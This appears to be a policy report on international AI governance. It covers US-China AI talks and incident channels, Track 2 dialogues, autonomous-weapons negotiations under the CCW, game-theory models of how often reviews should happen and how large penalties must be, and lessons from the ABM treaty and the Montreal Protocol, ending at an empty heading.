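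Biden and Xi themselves got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy, which the Pentagon had put in writing in 2022. In May 2024 a State Department official had publicly invited China and Russia to say the same. Six months of asking and a meeting between the leaders probably changed China's stated position.

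The statement may not have changed any weapon, since neither country was known to be planning to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But it could still matter later, because a Chinese general who wanted to automate part of that decision would have to argue against something Xi had endorsed.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

| Meeting in 2026 | What the governments announced on AI | What they left open |
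|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | They would start an official dialogue | The date, the agenda and who would lead it |
| Trade consultations, New York, 20 September | They held the first session | How experts on testing would take part |
| Washington, 23–25 September | They would hold another round by November and set up a channel for AI incidents | Who would staff the channel and what would count as an incident |
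| Shenzhen, 19 November | By the American account, humans would stay involved in military decisions | What "involved" means and which decisions it covers |

The Beijing visit was the first by an American president in nine years. Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* says the leaders had a constructive discussion of AI and decided to start the dialogue. The visit's main economic result, a Board of Trade, dealt with less sensitive goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that this left the hardest questions, including AI, advanced chips and export controls, "outside the room".

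Hass predicted after the visit that the two governments would want to show some progress by the leaders' next meeting in September. They held the dialogue's first session three days before Xi's visit to Washington began. The leaders' meeting therefore seems to have worked as a deadline, as the Paris summit did for companies that had promised safety frameworks.

The first session took place within the trade consultations, which give the dialogue regular dates and negotiators who can reach their presidents quickly. But trade officials might swap a concession on AI for one on soybeans, and few of them know how to test a model. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For that, each side would have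 to send people who run such tests.

The summit in Washington "produced no major breakthroughs", CBS News reported, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to the White House, they agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese account gave more weight to jointly preventing misuse and keeping AI "always under human control" (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

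### An alert channel without a procedure

The incident channel is the best candidate for something that would not exist without the talks, because it takes both governments to run. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, a prompt warning from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

Washington must know about an AI incident before it can send an alert. Even the new state laws give developers days to report an incident, which is far too long in a crisis. Companies would need a quicker way to reach whoever sends the alert, and the two governments would need to agree in advance which events justify one. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in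 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### The Shenzhen agreement on military AI

After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The agreement is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached on nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone strike on a single truck would fall under the first phrase but perhaps not the second. An officer who approves 200 targets in a minute is also "involved", but has hardly any control over the decisions.

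Changes to the Pentagon's rules could show whether the meeting had an effect. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 Trump ordered an update of its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. If the Pentagon tightens the directive again after Shenzhen and cites the agreement as a reason, the meeting will have steered American policy. If it leaves the directive unchanged, the agreement probably described what the military already planned to do. A similar change in China would be much harder for outsiders to see.

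The talks have not slowed the competition over chips. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement. That is plausible for accidents and escalation, which both countries want to avoid whoever is ahead, but less plausible for anything that would require China to accept a slower pace while the United States was also trying to slow it by other means.

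### How Track 2 talks are supposed to work

Edelman, who has worked in government, says officials don't have time to discuss every question for a hundred hours or write a fifty-page study of it. Track 2 participants do have the time. They meet in private, look for policies that both countries might accept, and brief officials at home. The officials can then adopt an idea, change it or deny any involvement in it.

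Suppose a retired American admiral and a Chinese professor discuss a ban on using AI to probe each other's nuclear warning systems. Each asks officials at home for their objections. The Chinese side worries that the ban would cover ordinary spying, so at the next meeting the two narrow the wording. A year later, a diplomat puts the narrower version on an official agenda as her own idea. If she had proposed the first draft, the other government might have rejected it in public and then found it hard to reverse its position.

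Participants in Edelman's own dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, focus on how the two countries could stumble into a conflict. Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, since the governments don't trust each other. Both fear that criminals or terrorists will use AI for hacking or biological weapons. Hass adds that progress is "very jagged", and several meetings may seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot.

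The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together more scientists than security experts. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. The group first met in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Unlike the Brookings group, it publishes statements signed by its participants, which attracts public attention but somewhat reduces deniability.

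### Did officials adopt any of their ideas?

The most promising case is the scientists' Beijing statement of March 2024. It proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving their designers about whether they could cross the other lines. Two months later, the ministers' statement from Seoul named several of the same dangers.

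The ministers' statement closely resembles the Beijing statement, but the ministers could have found these ideas elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic had already written some of them into their safety frameworks in 2023. Bengio signed the Beijing statement while leading the scientific report that the summits had commissioned, so he could have carried the ideas to officials without the dialogue. China did not join the ministers' statement, although the main reason for meeting in Beijing was to bring Chinese and Western views together.

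Inside China, the dialogues may have had influence through people rather than texts. In early 2025 Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University, where Yao teaches, formed a network to represent China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Scientists who had spent time with foreign colleagues were well placed to help. But China also needed a counterpart to the Western institutes, so it would have had reason to create one without the dialogues.

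There is less evidence that the Brookings dialogue influenced policy. In their conversation about it, Edelman and Hass do not name a policy that either government took from their meetings, though as participants they had good reason to mention one. Edelman's aim of avoiding unintended conflict resembles Bessent's aim for the official talks, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But any official who had read about AI systems breaking into computer networks could have arrived at the same aim without the dialogue.

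Before the promise on nuclear weapons in Lima, American officials already had the policy and had openly asked China to match it. That is enough to explain the promise, so it is not clear evidence that unofficial talks worked, even though experts had long discussed the danger of automated launches.

There is no well-documented case of officials taking an AI policy from Track 2 talks. This is weak evidence against the talks, because their deniability hides successes as well as failures. To show that a policy came from the talks, researchers would need an official's testimony or a draft that passed from the talks to officials. Historians found such evidence about Cold War talks only decades later.

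### The scientists and the missile treaty

Supporters of Track 2 often point to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War have discussed nuclear weapons since 1957. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing missiles that could shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. If one country could block most of the other's missiles, the other would build more to get through, and in a crisis it might fear that its enemy was about to strike first.

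The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made this argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964. Soviet participants were sceptical. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who could not see why anyone would limit weapons that only defended people. Yet in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

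The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that American experts had developed the theory of arms control, persuaded their own government of it, and then spread it to the Soviet Union through contacts such as the Pugwash conferences. In his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista found that these contacts gave Soviet scientists arguments to use at home. The centralised Soviet state was hard for outsiders to influence, but once its leaders accepted an idea, they could act on it quickly.

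Sceptics can explain the treaty without crediting the scientists. Missile defences were very expensive, and a country could overwhelm them by putting several warheads on each missile. In August 1969 the US Senate narrowly allowed an American system to go ahead. The Soviet Union then had good reason to stop a race in which the Americans had better computers and radar. The timing supports this view, since Soviet leaders had heard the scientists' argument years earlier but accepted it only when they faced a serious American programme.

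But their interests alone do not explain why they chose this treaty. The Soviet Union could have answered an American defence by expanding its own. Its leaders would have preferred a limit on both countries' defences only if they believed that defences could make a war more likely, and scientists had been explaining why since 1964. The most reasonable reading is that the two governments' interests determined when they were ready for a deal, and that the scientists strongly influenced its terms.

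If that is right, Track 2 talks on AI are worth holding even when official relations are bad, because someone has to work out proposals before a crisis makes leaders want one. Evangelista's finding suggests that a good idea may spread slowly in China and then take effect quickly. Officials in Washington may consider it sooner, but the next president may drop it.

AI is also harder to negotiate over than missile defence in other ways. It took eight years to get from Udaipur to the treaty, but a frontier model can be surpassed within months. Satellites could count missile sites, but they can't show what a company is training in a data centre. The Soviet and American governments also owned the weapons they agreed to limit, whereas companies own most frontier models.

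### Rival organisations

Both governments are recruiting other countries while they talk to each other. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific countries later that year. China and 28 other countries, mostly from the Global South, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026). The organisation is likely to have its headquarters in Shanghai, and Chinese officials present it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation.

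The United States does not want such a body. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. The US government prefers partnerships such as Pax Silica, which gained ten members at its June summit and now has 24.

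The American case against a global body is that it would be slow and would let governments with no AI industry, or with a habit of censorship, help write rules for American companies. Those companies would obey them, while rivals in a closed system might not. Bessent argues that America's technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. On this view, a direct channel to Beijing deals with the real dangers without giving anyone else control.

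This case is strongest on speed, since two governments can agree on an alert system in a week and the UN cannot. It is weaker on safety, because leading in AI does not make a country's own models safe. Two American models, for example, completed the British institute's hardest cyber test.

China argues that AI should not belong to a few rich countries, and that the United States is using chip controls to keep others behind. An organisation that offers training, computing power and open models gives poorer countries something they have asked for at the UN. Chinese commentators add that American curbs only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was many years behind.

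China's case also has weaknesses. China calls for human control of AI, but few of its developers have published the results of any risk tests. Other members may doubt that an organisation founded by China and based in Shanghai would criticise a Chinese company.

Competition for members could speed up AI. If China offers Kenya cheap computing power, the United States has a reason to offer better chips, and Kenya gets more AI sooner, which may be good for Kenyans. However, neither side gains members by asking them to do more testing.

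The two governments can still agree to the same text. On 2 September 2026, at a meeting hosted by the United States, the G20's innovation ministers, including China's, adopted a consensus statement supporting pro-innovation policy. Both governments already wanted faster AI development, so the statement required no concession from either and is poor evidence that either would accept a limit on it.

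Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. A short list of who answers the incident channel and which events they must report would be more useful than another joint statement, and the two presidents could agree on it without the other G20 leaders' approval.

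## Whether meeting more often would help

If Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December as planned, it will be their fourth meeting in about seven months. Meetings in the AI Summit Series have become less frequent. Just under seven months passed between the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, about nine between Seoul and Paris, and 12 between Paris and New Delhi. The Geneva summit in June 2027 will come 16 months after New Delhi.

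### The case for shorter gaps

AI changes a lot between summits. At the time of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, AI models were failing the British testing institute's small-network test. By that November, with the next summit still seven months away, they had passed its hardest one.

Even a summit every six months would have been too slow to affect the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came within days of the institute's test. Officials who want to influence a launch need someone at the company they can call that week. Ministers who only need the facts can read the short updates that scientists now publish between their main reports.

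Another argument for meeting more often is that promises are forgotten if nobody reviews them. For example, the danger thresholds that governments planned in Seoul were missing from the Paris statement nine months later. The governments had met again, but they had not held a review meeting, where parties report on earlier promises and question one another about them. An extra summit in between would have helped only if the host had put the thresholds on the agenda.

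Supporters of frequent meetings also expect repeated contact to build trust. It did among the students in Ostrom's experiments, but the same people took part in every round. Britain and the United States both changed governments between the Seoul and Paris summits, so many of the people who had got to know each other had left. Trust is probably easier to build in an unofficial dialogue whose members stay for years than at summits where the host and guest list change each time.

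### How the next meeting could make a promise worth keeping

Elm and Fir, the two imaginary developers, both race if they play the prisoner's dilemma once. They may hold back if they expect to play again, because a developer that races now could prompt its rival to race later.

As before, a country that races alone gets 5 points, while each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A review at the end of every round shows what each has done. Fir holds back until it learns that Elm has raced, then races in every later round. If Elm races, it gains 1 point in that round but loses 2 points in every round after.

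How much later rounds matter to Elm depends on how likely the contest is to still be open. Once one developer has a lead that nobody can close, its rivals can no longer punish it. Let w be the chance that the contest is still open when the next round starts. (An impatient company would give the next round less weight than w.) Restraint is worth 4 + 4w + 4w² + …, or 4/(1 − w). Racing is worth 5 in the first round and 2 in each later one, or 5 + 2w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good as racing if w is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or one-third.

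Now suppose the contest has a 25% chance of still being open after a year. With yearly reviews, w is 0.25, so Elm races. If the contest has the same chance of lasting through each six-month period it reaches, that chance is 50%, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Half-yearly reviews therefore raise w to 0.5, and Elm does better by keeping its promise.

| Time between reviews | Weight on the next round | Value of restraint | Value of racing | Elm's best choice |
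|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.25 | 5.33 | 5.67 | Race |
| Six months | 0.5 | 8 | 7 | Restrain |

The values are comparable only within a row, because a round in the second row lasts half as long.

With these numbers, reviews can be up to nine and a half months apart. The first two gaps between AI summits were shorter than that and the later ones are longer, but this is a coincidence, since nobody knows how long the real contest will last. If the example's contest had a 50% chance of lasting a year, yearly reviews would be enough. If the chance were 1%, even half-yearly reviews would be too far apart, and the two sides would have to review each other's conduct about every three months. Switching from yearly to half-yearly reviews changes Elm's choice only if the chance is between 11% and 33%.

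The result also depends on whether the review reveals what Elm did. Suppose each meeting has only some chance of exposing racing, and Fir keeps holding back until one does. With half-yearly meetings, Elm keeps its promise only if that chance is at least 50%. With quarterly meetings, 21% is enough. Meeting more often can therefore partly make up for weak detection, but it doesn't help if there is no chance of detection, as when delegates only read out prepared statements.

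AI summits have no inspectors, so participants can check only what developers publish or outsiders discover. A monthly meeting of ministers would not make it easier to find out whether a company has secretly started training a larger model.

Finally, Fir must respond. In this example it races, which hurts Fir less than holding back alone but makes the world more dangerous. With five developers, the three that kept their word would also suffer from a race between the other two. Sanctions aimed at the culprit would avoid this, but somebody has to be willing to impose them.

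The meetings must also have no known end. If Elm and Fir know which round is the last, neither can lose anything later by racing in it, so both will race in that round whatever happened before. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start. People in experiments often cooperate for a while anyway, but they have more reason to if the forum might continue. The Global Dialogue is weak on this point because its mandate names only two sessions.

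### What review does to promises and to behaviour

Reviewing one another's progress may change what people promise more than what they do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, using a game modelled on the Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own targets and then review one another's progress.

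The players were 195 students in Germany, in groups of five. Each had 20 chips, five worth 10 cents and 15 worth €1, and could keep them or give them to the group. Every chip given paid each member 5 cents. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a disaster cost every member €20. Above 50, the risk of disaster fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Each player did best by keeping their chips, even though the group as a whole did best if everyone gave all of theirs.

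The players first chose a group target, then pledged individual amounts, and then gave chips in two stages. The targets and pledges weren't binding. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades didn't affect anyone's earnings.

| When players graded one another | Proposed group target | Individual pledges | Chips given |
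|---|---|---|---|
| After pledging, before giving | About 13 chips higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Between the two stages of giving | No significant change | Higher | No significant change |
| After all giving | About 13 chips higher | Higher | 19% higher, but not quite significant |

These differences are relative to groups that gave no grades, where the average proposed target was about 79 chips. The 19% increase in the last row cut the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%. But a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in nine if the grades had no effect. With only nine or ten groups in most versions, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

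The grades seem to have worked indirectly. Players who expected a review proposed higher targets, which led to higher pledges, and higher pledges made people expect more from the others. Players with high expectations then gave more. Almost everyone who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot.

One or two selfish players could ruin a group's result. Barrett and Dannenberg counted players who gave five or fewer chips in the first stage as free riders. The 11 most generous groups had one free rider in total, while the six least generous averaged more than one and a half per group. The other players gave less in the second stage after seeing what the free riders had done.

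If AI developers behave similarly, regular reviews might produce more ambitious safety frameworks but only slightly longer tests. If one company openly ignored its framework, that could also lead others to relax theirs, and OpenAI has already reserved the right to do so.

However, a review of AI developers might do more than the review in the experiment did. Every player could see every contribution, even in the version without grades, so the review added only praise and blame. At a review meeting on AI, a company might reveal something its rivals didn't know, such as how many days outside testers had spent on its latest model. The experiment also varied the timing of a single review but didn't test whether several would work better. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review harmed cooperation, and they recommend combining it with other measures.

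### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments began meeting about one use of AI, autonomous weapons, long before the summits started. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and attack targets without human intervention. Countries discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

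The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided in 2013 to hold a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Experts met informally in each of the next three years, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists the number of days the group met and the results up to 2023.

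| Year | Days of meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | First session of the formal group |
| 2018 | 10 | Ten guiding principles |
| 2019 | 7 | An eleventh principle; the treaty's members adopted all 11 |
| 2021 | 20 | No substantive report |
| 2022 | 10 | A decision to study proposals more intensively |
| 2023 | 10 | Broad agreement that countries must not use such weapons if they can't do so lawfully |

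More meeting days did not bring more progress. The group met for 20 days in 2021 and adopted no substantive report, though it may have already settled the easier questions. Its main point of agreement in 2023 was close to something the treaty's members had already affirmed in December 2021.

The group's instructions changed just as slowly. At the end of 2021 the members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. From 2024 it had three years to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, according to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security*. It met for two more weeks in 2026, and that November the members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again leaving the legal status open.

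In October 2026, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution calling for negotiations, and only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

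The expert group now has until 2028 to write a text. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Farge's Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed treaty negotiations, and Brazil's ambassador said that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

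Before the conference, countries disagreed about how often to meet. Brazil and its partners wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The Peruvian diplomat who led the drafting suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Russia and the United States said they preferred open-ended discussions. Regular meetings without a deadline suit a government that wants no new rules, because it can take part every year without ever having to refuse a finished text.

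The treaty's 128 members last adopted a new protocol in 2003, so the consensus rule clearly makes agreement difficult, but it is not the only obstacle. Russia and the United States oppose binding rules because they are developing these weapons and want the freedom to use them, and more meeting days in Geneva would not change that. Some observers and former military officers want countries to be ready to start a separate process in which no single state has a veto. But a treaty that a hundred willing countries wrote that way would not bind Russia or the United States unless they chose to join.

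The talks have still had some value, although nothing they have produced so far requires any country to give up a weapon. According to SIPRI, countries increasingly support a two-part approach, which would ban the weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest. They disagree about which weapons to ban and which to restrict. If a new government in Washington or Moscow changed its country's position, diplomats could build on this work.

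The AI summits don't need consensus, because governments that dislike a declaration can decline to sign it. This let the series move much faster, and companies made pledges less than seven months after the first summit. But the freedom not to sign gives unwilling governments no reason to change their minds, and more frequent summits would meet the same resistance from Washington.

### Three schedules for the summits

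Velasco and colleagues compared three schedules for the series in early 2025, when they still described its practice as a summit every six months.

| Schedule | How it would work | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly summits with continuing work | Working groups and online meetings, perhaps every quarter, carry on between summits | Predictable and easier to organise | May react too slowly, and depends on people staying active between summits |
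| Flexible half-yearly summits | A summit about every six months, on a date the organisers can move | More frequent contact at a high level | Uncertain dates and a heavy burden on everyone |
| Yearly summits with interim meetings | A core group of countries meets once between summits for technical discussions | Combines political attention with expert work | Could divide countries into two tiers, and needs rules on who may attend |

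They recommended yearly summits with interim meetings, which would have leaders meet less often than before. The yearly summit would keep heads of government involved and give everyone a date for announcements. At the interim meeting, experts and ministers would discuss new scientific findings, check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next summit. The summit host could hold this meeting at home, online or in another country.

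This fits the repeated game well. Elm's choice depends on how soon someone checks its conduct, and a president doesn't have to do the checking. A yearly summit with one interim meeting gives two reviews a year, if the people at the interim meeting can tell whether a developer has kept its word. Staff from the testing institutes can judge that better than foreign ministers can.

The memo offers less evidence for its claim that regular meetings strengthen commitment. It cites experience in other forums but doesn't measure the effect. The weapons talks show that a forum can meet regularly for years with little commitment from the countries that matter most. The summits became yearly, but without the interim meetings. In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues again called for technical meetings to complement the summits.

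### What frequent meetings cost

Every extra meeting takes up officials' time, and small governments have the least to spare. Five large AI meetings took place between 15 June and 20 July 2026, in France, the United States, Switzerland and China. If a country has two officials who work on AI, and each meeting takes one of them three weeks to prepare for, attend and report on, eight meetings a year would use about a quarter of their combined working time. Doubling the number of meetings would raise that to half, leaving the same two people less time to write the country's own rules. Small countries would probably miss meetings as a result, leaving the large ones to decide more without them.

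A shortage of money can also limit meetings. The weapons group had a mandate to meet for ten days in 2017, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), but met for only five. SIPRI reports that organisers cancelled several expert meetings under the same convention that year for lack of funding. The AI summits have no permanent staff, so a faster schedule would leave each new host less time to learn the job. Velasco and colleagues warn that summits too close together could become repetitive and achieve little.

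Participants also need time to do what they promised. If the Paris summit had come four months after Seoul instead of nine, more companies might have arrived with only a draft of their safety framework, as xAI did. A company can report its latest test results every quarter, but a government that has promised a law usually needs more than a year to pass it.

The date of each review should therefore depend on the promise being reviewed. The organisers still have time to hold one interim meeting before the Geneva summit in June 2027, and it would not need a new declaration. They could invite the companies that signed in Seoul but had published no framework at the last count, and ask each one when it will publish.

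## What enforcement would add

A company that came to such a meeting without a safety framework would face awkward questions but no fine. Many critics think this is why the AI forums achieve so little. They argue that if there is no penalty for breaking a promise, only those who would have done the same anyway will keep it.

The Seoul pledge is evidence against the strictest version of this claim. Seven companies published frameworks around the deadline, although nobody could punish them for missing it, and some would probably have taken longer without a deadline. But writing a framework is easy. The claim is more convincing for promises that are hard to keep, such as a promise to halt a dangerous model. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly because it might have had to pause alone.

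### How large a penalty must be

In the prisoner's dilemma that Elm and Fir play, Elm gains 1 point by racing if Fir holds back (5 rather than 4) and 2 points if Fir also races (2 rather than 0). Suppose a regulator fines any developer it catches racing.

Elm cares about the average fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the average is below 1 point, Elm still does better by racing, whatever Fir does. If it is above 2 points, Elm does better by holding back, whatever Fir does, so it doesn't need to trust Fir. Between 1 and 2 points, the game becomes a stag hunt. For example, with an average fine of 1.5 points, racing gives Elm 3.5 if Fir holds back and 0.5 if Fir races. Elm then holds back if it thinks Fir is at least 50% likely to do the same.

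A moderate penalty can therefore make talks useful where neither would work alone. The fine makes it worthwhile for Elm to keep a promise to a partner it trusts, and the talks give it a reason to trust that partner. But the fine must be much larger when violations are hard to detect. If Elm has a 25% chance of getting caught, the fine must be more than 4 points to make any difference and more than 8 to make trust unnecessary. For the largest developers, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is close to zero on this scale.

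### What research on treaties has found

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the best broad evidence on enforcement in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They reviewed 224 studies that measured the effects of international treaties and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail.

These studies measured different things, from pollution to child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, as Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 6%, with a standard error of 3%, the Z-statistic is 2. Chance alone would rarely produce a score that high.

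Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect as a group. Among these treaties, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing bodies, was the only design choice linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which counts against AI forums that rely on disclosure and review.

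However, governments choose which treaties to join and whether to include penalties. They may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), part of a long dispute about this problem, accepts that this selection bias exists but argues that a treaty can both attract willing governments and constrain them afterwards.

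A high score can come from a large effect or just from a lot of data, so it doesn't show how much good a treaty did. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied many treaties too little to detect a benefit. None of the evidence concerns voluntary pledges by companies.

Some of the findings favour meetings over penalties. Poirier told Nautilus, a science magazine, that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. This may be because a country that breaks a trade agreement risks losing the trade. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from the time of signing than after the treaty had become law. Poirier suggests that negotiations may matter more than legal force because they bring officials, campaigners and journalists together. But the same pattern could appear if governments tend to sign treaties when they are already changing their policies.

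Treaties that came out of smaller forums also did better, especially those with fewer than about five countries. This is more encouraging for the talks between the United States and China than for the 163 delegations at the Global Dialogue.

### Do governments break promises on purpose?

Lawyers and political scientists were arguing about enforcement long before the AI summits. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally try to keep their agreements. Negotiators have already adjusted the text to suit their governments' interests, and officials follow established rules because reconsidering each one would take too much time. An official who wants to break a treaty openly has to persuade many colleagues.

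On this view, most breaches have causes other than a decision to cheat. The text may be unclear, the government may lack the staff or money to comply, or circumstances may have changed. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and unlikely to solve such problems. It makes more sense to clarify the rule, help the struggling country and make every country's conduct visible.

Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove their assumption. They ask how one would count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The opposite assumption, that governments keep their word only when it suits them, is just as hard to test.

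In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that governments comply so often because they promise so little. They give the analogy of a school board member who supports cuts to music budgets. She finds that her district's orchestras now rehearse much less but make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras have probably switched to easier music.

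One measure of a treaty's difficulty is its "depth", meaning how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% survives if a country that cheats faces two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

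The AI pledges fit this account well. Companies mostly kept the shallow promise to publish a document, while the deeper promise to stop has weakened. But Chayes and Chayes can also explain part of the record. The Seoul text didn't make clear who should judge whether a risk was tolerable, and a small signatory may have had nobody who could write a serious framework. A clearer text and expert help might be enough for that company, but a large developer that expects to lose customers by waiting needs another reason to wait.

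### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty that changed an industry. The Earth.Org article *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Governments penalized countries that did not join, helped poorer members, and kept tightening the rules.

Members stopped importing the listed chemicals from non-members in 1990. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing non-members' products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside therefore lost customers and suppliers, and lost more each time another country joined.

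The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on exports of advanced chips. Belfield proposes that only countries whose safety rules meet an international agency's standards should be able to import them. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, so a few governments could in principle control access. The United States currently uses its chip controls to stay ahead of China, so Chinese companies could not escape them by testing their models more carefully. Even countries that could not import the chips could still download open-weight models.

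Poorer countries had reason to resist the ozone rules because replacing the chemicals would cost them money. In 1990 the treaty's members set up a fund to pay the extra costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for financial help.

Frontier AI developers don't need aid, since they are already rich and mainly fear losing their lead. But aid could persuade other countries to support a common rule. For example, Kenya could get access to chips and trained testers in return for buying only models that had passed an agreed test. Developers that skipped the test would then lose Kenya as a customer.

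The ozone rules also became stricter without a new treaty each time. In 1987 governments planned to halve the use of CFCs, the main chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. Members can make such adjustments by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach a consensus, and the new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them.

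An AI treaty would need a process for updating its rules like the ozone treaty's, but faster. The ozone treaty's scientific panels report at least every four years, and an AI rule could be badly out of date by then. Majority voting would also be much harder for the United States and China to accept, because other countries could tighten limits on American and Chinese companies.

The treatment of Russia supports both sides of the compliance debate. In 1995 the Russian government said it would miss the 1996 deadline because its economy had collapsed. The other members restricted Russian exports of the chemicals, and donor countries helped pay to close the factories, which stopped production in 2000. Russia lacked the capacity to comply, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but other countries used a trade penalty as well as aid.

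The ozone negotiators also had the advantage that DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, could support a ban and expect to stay in business by selling substitutes. AI developers have no equivalent substitute, because the abilities that let a model find security flaws for a defender also help an attacker.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

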